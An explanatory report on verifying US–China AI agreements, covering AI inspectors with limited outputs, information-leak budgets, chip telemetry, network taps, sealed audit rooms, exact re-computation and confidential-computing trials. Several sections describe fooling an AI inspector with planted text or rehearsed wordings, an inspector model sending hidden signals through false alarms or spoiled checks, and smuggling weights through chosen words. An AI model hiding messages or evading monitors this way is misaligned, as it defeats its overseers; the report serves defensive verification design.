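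The answers to a thousand questions could leak at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is trivial compared with the size of a large model's weights. Extracting one terabyte at 2 bits a question would take four trillion questions, and the inspector would need about 11 million years to answer them at the average speed in Rowstron's tests.

Cryptographic keys are much smaller. A 256-bit key could in principle leak through 128 questions, which would take about three hours at the same speed. The inspecting side would have to get the inspector to use all four answers as a code for two digits of the key at a time. For example, "Unsure" could mean that the next two digits are 1 and 0. With yes-or-no questions about one digit at a time, the inspecting side would need 256 questions.

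Most honest questions reveal much less. If both sides are 99% sure that the answer will be yes, the average information in it is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

| Questions | Four answers, maximum | Yes or no, equally likely | Yes or no, one answer 99% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 bits | 40 bits | 3 bits |
| 128 | 256 bits | 128 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 81 bits |

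The last column shows an average. The rare unexpected answer carries far more information, about 6.6 bits, which is appropriate because that is the answer the inspection is meant to find.

The choice of questions therefore matters as much as their number. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of an agreement that limits computer code to 5% of a model's training data. Asking whether a training run kept to that limit reveals little if everyone expects that it did. But a state could also ask whether the share was above 50%, then above 25%, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven questions would reveal the share to within one percentage point, and developers like to keep their mix of training data secret.

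Rowstron suggests that the inspected side could approve each question before the inspector answers it. This would stop a search like that one, but it would also warn a cheating state what the inspector was about to look for. Fixing the list of questions in the treaty would avoid arguments during the visit, but it would rule out the follow-up questions that made the inspector effective in the tests. As a compromise, the treaty might fix the topics and let the inspecting side choose a few follow-up questions within each.

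The limit also has to cover more than one visit. Rowstron's 80 bits apply to a single session, so four sessions could reveal a 256-bit key that one session could not. Even in his own tests, seven of the 21 inspections used more than 40 questions, and the longest used 54. Two states would need one allowance per site that shrinks with each question across all visits, perhaps for as long as the secret matters.

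Information can leak outside the answers too. If the inspecting side can distinguish 1,000 response times, the delay could carry another 10 bits, five times as much as the answer. Rowstron proposes making every reply take the same time, say 20 minutes, but did not implement this. It would lengthen the average inspection from under an hour to nearly 13 hours, which seems reasonable. Stopping an inspection also reveals information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of transcripts in which one AI questions another, concludes that disclosure can build up even when every statement is accurate, and that overseers should count what aborted exchanges reveal.

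The log is a more serious exposure. At the end of a session, the inspector writes a full record, including its reasoning and its exchanges about the files, and encrypts it so that only the inspected side can read it. Both sides get a copy. The 80-bit limit therefore holds only while the encryption is secure, and a rival could store the log for decades, hoping to steal the key. Between states, it would be safer to give the inspected side the log and the other side only its hash.

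All these figures are upper limits. How much an actual system leaks has to be measured separately, and the minimal-disclosure work that Daley cites did this for only six narrow tasks.

### Checking the files against the chips

Even a perfect answer applies only to the files the inspected side handed over. A state could commit to a clean set of code and run something else. A commenter on *Auditor in a box*, a post describing a similar system built on openly available models, objected that data submitted by the parties is too easy to tamper with and that the inspector should query the data centre directly.

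The post distinguishes a positive commitment, that a certain program ran, from a negative one, that nothing forbidden ran elsewhere. It relies on a human evaluator to check the negative commitment. The evaluator has access to the whole laboratory, decides what to ask and returns from time to time. An AI company might accept such an evaluator, but rival states want an AI inspector because they don't want to admit a person with that access.

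Physical readings offer some help, because training a model and serving it to customers affect a chip's power use, memory and temperature differently. In a 2026 experiment described in *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, Rahman and Tajdari took such readings from Nvidia chips once a second and used them to classify what language models were doing. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate at choosing between two categories, without access to the weights, training data or training settings.

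That accuracy is useful, but too low to justify accusing anyone. If the errors were spread evenly across types of work, 1,000 checks of permitted work would produce 18 false alarms. The readings also come from the chip's own monitoring software, which the inspected side might tamper with, and a developer might deliberately make training look like customer service. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal, aims to catch such deception with equipment outside the chips. A thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors would surround six graphics cards.

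Readings might also show how much training took place. In *FLOP around and find out*, an inspecting team had access to a two-chip machine but not to the code running on it. The team calibrated its method on sample training runs, then estimated the number of training operations from power use, memory traffic and the data passing between the chips. A limit on training would restrict this number, but the team tested its method on only two chips, and a data centre might have 10,000.

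*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing what share of the chips is training reveals little about compliance with more detailed rules, and that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. Collecting that evidence requires hardware around the chips to monitor them and an inspector to read the results. An AI inspector could then compare the files with the readings, so anyone cheating would have to falsify both consistently.

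### Text planted to mislead the inspector

A language model reads both instructions and data as text, and may mistake one for the other. The inspected side can exploit this by hiding text in its files that steers the inspector towards a favourable verdict. Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent this, because the inspector has to read the files to judge them.

He relies on deterrence. The commitment fixes every file, so the inspected side must plant the text before the inspection begins, and once the inspector reads the text, it becomes part of the signed record. The inspecting side can also ask whether the files contain any such text. If the inspected side hides a file from the search results, the inspector may notice when it later finds the file another way.

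This could work between companies, where a court can order the inspected side to produce the record. It is much weaker between states, because a cheating state would hold the only key to the evidence against it, and no court could make the state hand it over. A treaty could treat refusal as a violation, but an honest state would also have good reason to refuse, since the record contains its secrets.

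The inspected side may also be able to practise deceiving the inspector. If the inspector uses a public model, anyone can run a copy and try different wordings until one works reliably. *Auditor in a box* describes this as one of the main difficulties of its approach, because an unfamiliar model is hard to deceive at the first attempt and practice weakens that protection.

An inspector can also miss faults without any planted instructions. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI verifiers on reports about computer networks. The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound reports. Each version had a visible fault, such as an out-of-date snapshot or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24 altered reports. A simple program with rules for those four faults rejected all 24 and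 accepted the six sound ones.

Both verifiers ran on smaller OpenAI models, and a stronger model might have done better. Still, a clean verdict is worthless if the inspector accepts everything, and the inspecting state can find out whether it does only by testing it on known violations. The result also suggests using ordinary software, which planted text cannot persuade, to check anything the two states can define exactly, and the language model to check the rest.

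### False alarms and appeals

An AI inspector that raises too many false alarms may help a state cheat. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a proposal for monitoring data centres, expected inspector agents to flag so many innocent things that a cheating state could persuade the other side to ignore the agents' warnings.

Suppose an honest facility faces 40 questions, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. At a 1% error rate, it is still 33%. Two states could not treat every bad answer as a violation, so they would have to agree in advance how many bad answers count as one, or which answers trigger a second look.

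*Auditor in a box* proposes an appeals process. A flagged party can submit evidence that clears it or suggest a better question. The inspector considers the submission inside the sealed environment, under rules both sides have signed. Such evidence should be available to an innocent party but not to a guilty one. According to the post, appeals could therefore settle almost any dispute, which would let designers make the inspector more sensitive.

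That seems too hopeful for rival states. A state may be unable to prove that a strange piece of code is harmless, particularly if the explanation involves a military secret that it won't show any inspector. Appeals also give a cheating state more chances to find wording that works. The post's answer is a public ledger of every appeal, successful or not, so that repeated attempts stand out.

But the ledger allows the kind of leak that the four answers prevent. For each successful appeal, a language model inside the sealed environment would write a summary a few words long. Five words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry about 66 bits, most of Rowstron's allowance for an entire session. It would be safer to have the model choose from a short list of standard reasons.

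### Whose model does the inspecting

Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust an inspector that the other side built. An openly published model is the obvious compromise because both can study it, and *Auditor in a box* takes this approach. However, the inspected side can also practise against the model before an inspection, and the best open model may be less capable than the private ones.

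A commenter on the post suggested a secret model instead, arguing that it may be enough for one side to trust the model. The inspecting state relies on the verdict, so it could bring its own model. The inspected state would then worry about hidden signals in the model's answers. For example, the model might report a false violation whenever it found a laboratory using a certain training technique. An appeal would clear the laboratory, but the rival would have learned that the laboratory used the technique. The commenter thought this might be acceptable, since even in the worst case only a few bits would leak.

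States have usually preferred their own inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counted 61 verification mechanisms in two-party arms control agreements and found that the parties inspected each other directly in 58 of them. In agreements with more members, 53% of mechanisms worked this way, and the rest used an outside organisation or a body set up by the treaty.

The secret model fits that history better than a shared open one, and it probably suits rival states better too. The inspecting state needs to trust the model's judgement, while the inspected state mainly needs to trust the filter and the sealed environment, which are much easier to check than a language model. But the inspecting state would be sending a valuable model into its rival's territory, where a flaw in the sealed hardware could expose the model's weights as well as the files.

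The same commenter proposed a panel of five models from five countries, with a gate that passes on only the majority's answer. At least three models would have to collude to send a hidden signal. A panel could also reduce mistakes. If each model wrongly clears 10% of violations, and their mistakes are independent, the majority clears fewer than 1%. But the mistakes of models trained on similar data are unlikely to be independent, and a planted text that works on one model may work on several. The two governments would also have to find five countries whose models they both accept.

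## A monitoring system for a data centre whose owner is not trusted

An AI inspector that reads only the files it receives is easy to cheat, because the inspected state can hand over the wrong ones. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) proposes instead that equipment at the data centre record everything that passes in and out of the AI chips. The inspecting state would later have a random sample of these recordings checked.

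Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation. Cankaya published the proposal as a working draft, partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system. Some parts are ordinary products. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Other parts are prototypes or have not been built.

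The draft assumes that the inspected state may be working with all its companies to break the agreement, and that the inspecting state may be working with all of its own to steal weights, code and customer data. The agreement might require states to register their models before using them, and might ban uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose.

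Neither side has to trust a complex chip that the other made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. They do have to trust a few simple optical parts, such as a splitter that sends the light from one glass fibre into two, but both sides can check those under an ordinary microscope.

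### From a request to a commitment

When a user asks a chatbot a question, the question travels through a network cable to a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back through the same cable. A *network tap*, supplied by the inspecting state, copies the traffic in both directions, so the rival state can't decide afterwards which traffic to report. This safeguard works only if the chips have no other connection to the outside world.

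The tap divides the traffic into slices, without separating one user's question from another's, and computes a hash of each slice. Agentic Witnessing uses the same kind of cryptographic commitment for files. The tap's circuits perform only this task and nobody can reprogram them, so neither side has much to attack. Only the hashes leave the building, so users' questions and the answers stay secret from the inspecting state.

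However, a rival's device now handles all the inspected state's traffic, and it might hide stolen information in the hashes it sends. A splitter therefore gives the inspected state a copy of every outgoing hash, which it compares with its own calculation. The tap adds no timestamps, since their last digits could carry a message. The inspected state also converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. It can send the hashes in batches to disguise their timing. To protect the inspecting state, another splitter returns the converted signal to the tap, which checks that nobody changed the hashes on the way out.

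The inspected state keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest that lists what each stretch of traffic contains, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. The manifest helps the inspecting state choose what to examine, and a false entry does no lasting harm because a later check can expose it.

### The audit room

Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random and sends them back as a challenge. Because the choice is random, the inspected state can't know which records to prepare. The challenge arrives through a one-way optical link, so the inspected state's secrets can't leave through it.

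If our user's question is in the sample, the inspected state must deliver the original traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation to a sealed audit room inside its own data centre. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match the hash, the state fails the check.

The room contains at least three separate computer systems, including one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Their hardware and software come from different suppliers, so one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each system reconstructs the question and answer, compares them with the hash and the manifest, and reruns the declared model to see whether it produces the same answer. These checks protect the inspecting state against a false account of what the chips were doing.

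A computer simple enough to be secure is too slow to run a large model, so it can pass that job to ordinary AI chips. It gives them the input but not the recorded answer, so chips that have been tampered with can't return that answer without running the model.

An AI inspector then reads the reconstructed exchange and judges whether the use was allowed, which again protects the inspecting state. Cankaya thinks the software from Agentic Witnessing, with its four fixed answers, could do this without the sealed processor that Rowstron relies on. The inspecting state can also recheck old records with better software, so a state that cheats has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones. The inspected state, however, must store sensitive records, including its customers' conversations, for as long as the agreement requires.

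Finally, the three systems compare verdicts, and no message leaves the room unless the verdicts match. This protects the inspecting state from a forged all-clear and the inspected state from a false accusation. If nothing is wrong, the message may be only a list of the hashes checked. The message goes through the same conversion as the earlier hashes and reaches both states, so the inspected state sees everything its rival receives.

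Agreement is easier to reach on arithmetic than on judgement. Three copies of one inspector model would tend to make the same mistakes, but honest disagreements between different models would delay verdicts. If each of three models independently misjudged 1% of cases, at least one would be wrong in about 3% of them. For an inspecting state making 3,000 checks a day, that would mean about 89 disputes a day.

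The inspected state's secrets are also most at risk in the audit room, because a rival-controlled computer works directly on model weights there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room might be as small as three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Automated inspection still requires people in the building. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters, what they touch and how the taps are wired, along with random inspections of the optical parts. So a state could not keep foreigners out by using AI inspectors, though the foreigners would examine cables and seals rather than code.

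### Cheats who fear exposure

The system doesn't have to make cheating impossible. Cankaya assumes a *covert adversary*, a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a party that cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Such a party gives up when

*P* × *C* > *G*,

where *P* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of exposure and *G* is the expected gain. If *P* is 95%, the cost has to be only slightly larger than the gain, but if *P* is 10% it has to be more than ten times as large.

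This turns the usual problem of computer security around. An open attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed once, while a secret cheat is finished the first time anyone notices. Random checks exploit this. If a share *p* of all workloads breaks the rules, and the inspecting state checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When 1 workload in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

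| Workloads that break the rules | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

The number of checks needed to detect a given share of cheating does not depend on the size of the data centre, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

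However, the same share of forbidden requests amounts to more cheating at a larger site. Cankaya's reference case is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in a million were forbidden, there would be 17,000 forbidden requests a day, and 3,000 checks would have only a 0.3% chance of finding at least one. If the cheating and the checks both continued daily for a year, the chance would rise to about 67%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to detect a long campaign than a short, decisive one.

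The 95% figure also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If the AI inspector misses half of them, the chance of detection falls to 78%. A cheating state can also build a copy of the monitoring system at home and use only the tricks that work reliably against it. Cankaya proposes adding more layers, because the cheating state has to get past all of them every time.

None of this deters a state that doesn't mind exposure. If a secret project could give it the kind of permanent dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, *G* might exceed any penalty a rival could impose.

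### Error or cheating?

When a check fails, the two states know that something doesn't match, but not why. The inspected state may have cheated, or it may have recorded the wrong software version. The audit software may have made a mistake, or a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory.

If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, a system that makes 3,000 checks a day will produce about 11 false alarms a year. The inspecting state would soon wreck the agreement if it treated each one as a violation, but if it dismissed every alarm, its rival could explain away real violations as false alarms.

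The number of alarms can help distinguish cheating from faults. A state that broke the rules in 1 workload in 1,000 would set off about three genuine alarms a day, a hundred times the rate of false ones. A state that cheated in only 1 workload in 100,000 would raise the yearly total from 11 to about 22, and could plausibly blame each alarm on a fault. On Cankaya's fleet, that would still be 170,000 forbidden requests a day. Reducing false alarms may therefore be more useful than adding checks.

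Cankaya doesn't settle who should decide. Under the draft, the two states would agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. Repeating the check would be a sensible first step, because a mismatch that disappears probably began in the audit room. If it remains, other records from the same chip may show that the hardware was failing. After that, human investigators would probably have to go in.

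The design requires all three systems in the room to agree, so a majority vote can't settle a dispute. The inspected state's own system can block an unfavourable verdict, although the disagreement prompts an investigation. In a simplified variant called the Glass Perimeter, only the two rivals' computers examine each sample. If a check fails, a neutral third computer may join to judge how serious the apparent violation is. This variant is cheaper and allows a neutral judgment in a dispute, but routine checks have no independent observer. The two states would also have to find a third party they both trusted.

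Someone must still act on a finding of malice. Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement, as in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. That route would be little use between the United States and China, since each can veto the council's decisions. Each government would probably judge the other's mismatches for itself.

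Tolerating faults also creates a way to leak information. The inspecting state's computer could deliberately return a wrong result, and the blocked verdict would serve as a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants a limit on how many faults the two sides accept. The true figure could be higher, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. Eleven spoiled checks among the year's 1.1 million could in principle carry about 195 bits, most of a 256-bit cryptographic key, and they would look like the 11 expected false alarms.

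### Secrets hidden in ordinary answers

Messages may carry hidden information even when every one of them passes through a tap. An intruder who controls a server could steal a model's weights by encoding them in the model's replies to customers. Where two words would sound equally natural, one could stand for 0 and the other for 1. A state could use the same method to smuggle out the results of forbidden work on its own monitored chips.

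*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for model weights being smuggled out in a language model's responses. A language model uses a pseudo-random number to help choose each word or part of a word. These numbers are generated from a starting value called a seed, so anyone who has the seed and the conversation can repeat the choices. Small rounding differences between computers sometimes change the result, but in the paper's experiments only about 2% of the choices could have come out differently for this reason. An intruder who picks unlikely words anywhere else can be noticed.

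They tested the method on four openly available models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a collection of real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. In the main result, for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, an intruder trying to stay hidden could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might be out of date.

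The result assumes that the computer repeating the work is honest, that the logs are tamper-evident, and that the intruder neither knows which messages will be sampled nor has another way out of the building. The paper also gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If those rates applied to each of 3,000 daily checks, the first would mean up to 30 false alarms a day and the second about one every three days.

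The method protects large secrets much better than small ones. A terabyte over 200 days is 5 gigabytes a day, which is slow for stealing model weights but more than enough to send out a training method that fits into a few lines of code, or the written output of a secret AI project. The limit therefore helps the inspected state keep its models, but does much less to assure the inspecting state that no forbidden work is going on.

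*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that mainly measures this unexplained information. The better a permitted computation predicts the data leaving the site, the less room that data has for the results of undeclared work. Only the architecture and a plan for a prototype have been published so far.

### Repeating a computation to the last bit

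The remaining room for hidden messages comes largely from rounding. A chip stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the total. If a computer keeps only four digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. An AI chip adds huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and many engineers regard the resulting differences as random noise.

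Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that they are mostly not random. With the hardware, software and settings held constant, repeated runs produced identical results to the last bit, even on different physical copies of the same chip. The exceptions came from a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they happen to arrive. Someone who wants to repeat a computation exactly needs five pieces of information:

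- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how the operator divided the work between chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes while a model is answering users, and recording it takes a single number per step.

The audit room doesn't need the same chips as the data centre. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. For one of the model's two main types of block, the program's results exactly matched those of four kinds of chip (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). For the other, more complicated type, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) independently reproduced the results of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, on three generations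 of Nvidia chips without any errors.

Exact repetition makes each check pass or fail, which removes one of the inspected state's excuses. It also means that rounding errors can reveal hidden requests. If an operator secretly adds forbidden requests to a batch, the chips may add their numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding errors and makes the recorded answers fail the check.

The fingerprint does not always distinguish one batch size from another, though. In some of Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes gave exactly the same output. When the chips were reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the output, so extra requests would leave no trace in it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has built software for its V4 model that removes the effect altogether. A treaty might therefore have to require software in which batch size changes the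 output.

The computing power required is less of an obstacle. By a simple count of operations, repeating 3,200 exchanges a day, each about 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time would take about three high-end processors. Imitating the rounding multiplies that by at least ten, to 30 or more. A much heavier schedule, with 32,000 exchanges of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 2,750 processors, which is still few compared with a fleet of 200,000 AI chips.

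The experiments covered finished models answering requests on Nvidia hardware. The imitation program doesn't yet handle *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most of the leading systems are of this type, although Cankaya expects them to involve no new kind of arithmetic.

Training is a bigger gap, because a rival state may fear it most. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers of leading models already tend to prefer predictable alternatives. Chips also exchange far more data during training, so the taps would have to surround a whole cluster or sample extremely fast internal connections. The Glass Perimeter variant includes a speculative suggestion for this. Some newer training methods divide the work among groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally, and an auditor might be able to repeat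 one group's work.

### Proofs instead of an audit room

The inspected state would be safer if no rival computer handled its data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true, could make that possible. The inspected state would produce the proofs on its own machines, and the inspecting state would check them mathematically. Cankaya's draft treats such proofs as a backup plan, to replace the audit room if they become practical.

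The obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computing they need. One system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores, with a terabyte of memory, to prove a single run of a model with 81 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass through 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model.

Rinberg and colleagues reject the approach for everyday use because it takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. Cankaya is more hopeful, partly because the two seem to calculate the time per token differently. A separate proof for each new token does take hundreds of seconds. But an auditor already has the finished text and can check all 2,048 tokens in one pass, at about 0.4 seconds per token.

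Proving only a sample of the requests keeps the computation manageable. At 803 seconds a proof, 100 chips, or 0.05% of the 200,000-chip fleet, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed in a day, that would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

That calculation uses a model far smaller than the leading ones. Cankaya estimates that each proof for a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as much computation, which would bring the share of hardware to 0.5%. The estimate extends a trend from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one with more than a trillion, so it could be badly wrong.

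These proofs also work with whole numbers and don't reproduce a chip's rounding, so the comparison with the recorded answer is only approximate. Nobody has yet put the exact imitation of a chip inside a proof. Most systems also reveal the model's structure, which a developer may want to hide. And proving that a certain model gave a certain answer doesn't show that the answer was allowed. The AI inspector would have to judge that, and since it is also a language model, its verdict would need a proof too.

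### Data centres that nobody declared

Cankaya's system can show what declared chips are doing and make it harder to use them in secret, but a state could do its forbidden work in a building the inspecting state doesn't know about. This is the largest gap in the design, and better taps won't close it.

Baker and colleagues explain why this matters so much. They divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

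- declared models and outputs really came from the declared computations
- those models, data and code follow the rules
- known data centres do no undeclared work
- nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used for violations

A sensible cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheater will build a hidden one. The overall chance of detection is then 20%, and it would stay at 20% even if inspectors could detect 99% of violations at declared sites.

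Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification to avoid depending on one method. They base the proposal on published research and interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep a log of their activity | Requires trust in suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data moving between chips and compare it with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
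| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
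| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

Cankaya's design belongs mainly to the second layer, with some elements of the third. Someone has to install taps and sensors, so they cannot find a secret site. Chips that block forbidden work might help even in a hidden building, but only if manufacturers had built in the restriction before the chips disappeared. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology and apply to all four tasks, including the search for hidden data centres.

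The more people know about a secret data centre, the more likely it is that someone will report it, just as more random checks make detection more likely. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If the state manages with 20 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance, that falls to 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a large construction project would be harder to hide than a small team using chips that are already in place. A state can also threaten the families of people who talk, so a whistleblower programme may work much better in one country than in its rival.

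Monitoring the declared sites still makes cheating more expensive, because a state that can't misuse its existing data centres has to build and supply another in secret. But clean verdicts at those sites can shift suspicion elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the ten sites, and the next target might be a building that no AI inspector has entered.

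## Confidential computing in the test by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic

Rowstron only simulated the sealed processor that his AI inspector depends on, and nobody has built Cankaya's audit room. But in 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, ran a trial on real sealed hardware with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied a model and AISI supplied test questions. Neither could see what the other had supplied, and both approved the code that would run the questions through the model.

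Neither contribution was secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the organisers' December 2024 report by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that GPT-2, an old and freely available OpenAI model, stood in for Anthropic's private models. Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The trial could therefore show whether two organisations can work through the procedure, but not whether the hardware would protect secrets from a determined thief.

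### The sealed chip and its signature

The code ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on an Nvidia H100, the first AI chip to support confidential computing. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) explains that the sealed area covers the whole chip, including its memory. An ordinary processor still has to start the chip's programs, and it handles the weights and questions in readable form, so it needs sealing too. The test used an AMD processor with its own sealed mode.

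Neither side can look inside the sealed environment to see which program is running, so they rely on *attestation*. The hardware holds a private key, which it uses to sign a record of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the application. A separate service checks the signatures, and each side compares the record with what it expects. If someone has swapped in another program, the two don't match. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the sealed environment also switches off the debugging tools programmers normally use to watch or alter a running program.

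Nvidia and Microsoft ran the checking services in the trial. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run one, but both sides have to trust whoever does. A Chinese agency could set up its own service, but it would still depend on keys inside chips that American companies designed. Cankaya's audit room avoids that dependence by mixing suppliers.

### Twenty-eight minutes

Each side first set up a server holding its real contribution and a mock version, an invented file in the same format. This let a researcher write the test code using only the mock files. The researcher submitted the code with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it could run. Staff on both sides read and signed both the code and the rules.

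The servers then sent the model and the questions through encrypted channels into the sealed environment. The environment ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, deleting whatever was left.

All this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to do. If two states spent that long agreeing on each of the 3,000 daily checks in Cankaya's example, one day of monitoring would need 56 days of meetings, so they would have to approve the code once and reuse it. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser. Diplomats would probably want one too, but they would have to trust whoever programmed it.

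Releasing only the result protects the inspected side if the result contains little information. Sealed hardware would run a program whose "result" was a copy of the model weights, so the reviewers have to catch that in the code or forbid it in the output rules. Even in an honest test, the format of the result affects how much it reveals. If a test has 100 questions, each marked right or wrong, the total score carries at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, while a separate mark for each question carries up to 100 bits. The model's full answers would reveal far more, and a rival could use them to train an imitation.

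The researcher could also see GPT-2's internal structure. This did no harm because that structure is public, but developers usually want to hide the structure of their models. Evaluators may want to look deeper, for example to find abilities that stay hidden in ordinary tests. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving them selected signals from inside a model, but not the raw weights, and using a controlled exit to limit how much information they can take away.

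### Why the inspecting side has secrets too

Most of the precautions in an inspection protect the inspected state, but the inspecting state also needs to keep its test questions secret. Ben Harack, who studies international AI agreements at Oxford, gives two reasons. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge of such weapons (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). And a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass the test without making it any safer.

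Before sealed hardware, either the evaluators had to risk sending their questions to the developer, or the developer had to risk sending its model to the evaluators. Contracts and promises not to keep logs offered some protection. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside testing has mostly neglected the evaluators' privacy, and that people can't fully trust the results without it.

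If the questions are hidden, the inspected state can't tell whether they are what its rival claims. A supposed weapons test might include questions designed to find out what data the developer trained on. In the 2024 trial, both sides could read all the code, and only the model and the questions were hidden. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, proposes letting each side hide parts of its code as well. The other side could run its own tests on the hidden parts inside the sealed environment, and perhaps ask a human assessor to look at them. The report accepts that such tests may never be perfect, though they would make it harder to pass off a fake evaluation as a real one.

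A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how AVERI, a research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested one of Google's lighter Gemini models without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their questions. The questions were unreleased and came from the industry group MLCommons and the Singapore institute. OpenMined's announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, acknowledges that the non-profit's 2024 trial had not reached this milestone, because its files were public.

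The 2026 test is much better evidence that companies will use the method for things they care about. But it ran on Google's cloud, so Google owned the machines processing the questions it wasn't supposed to see. Evaluators can reasonably assume that Google won't take apart its own hardware to read a list of test questions, but a state hiding a military project would have a much stronger motive to tamper with its machines.

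### From companies to rival states

Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. He would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers never meant it to withstand an attack by a great power. He writes that if the United States or China tried hard to break today's versions, it might be foolhardy to assume they would fail.

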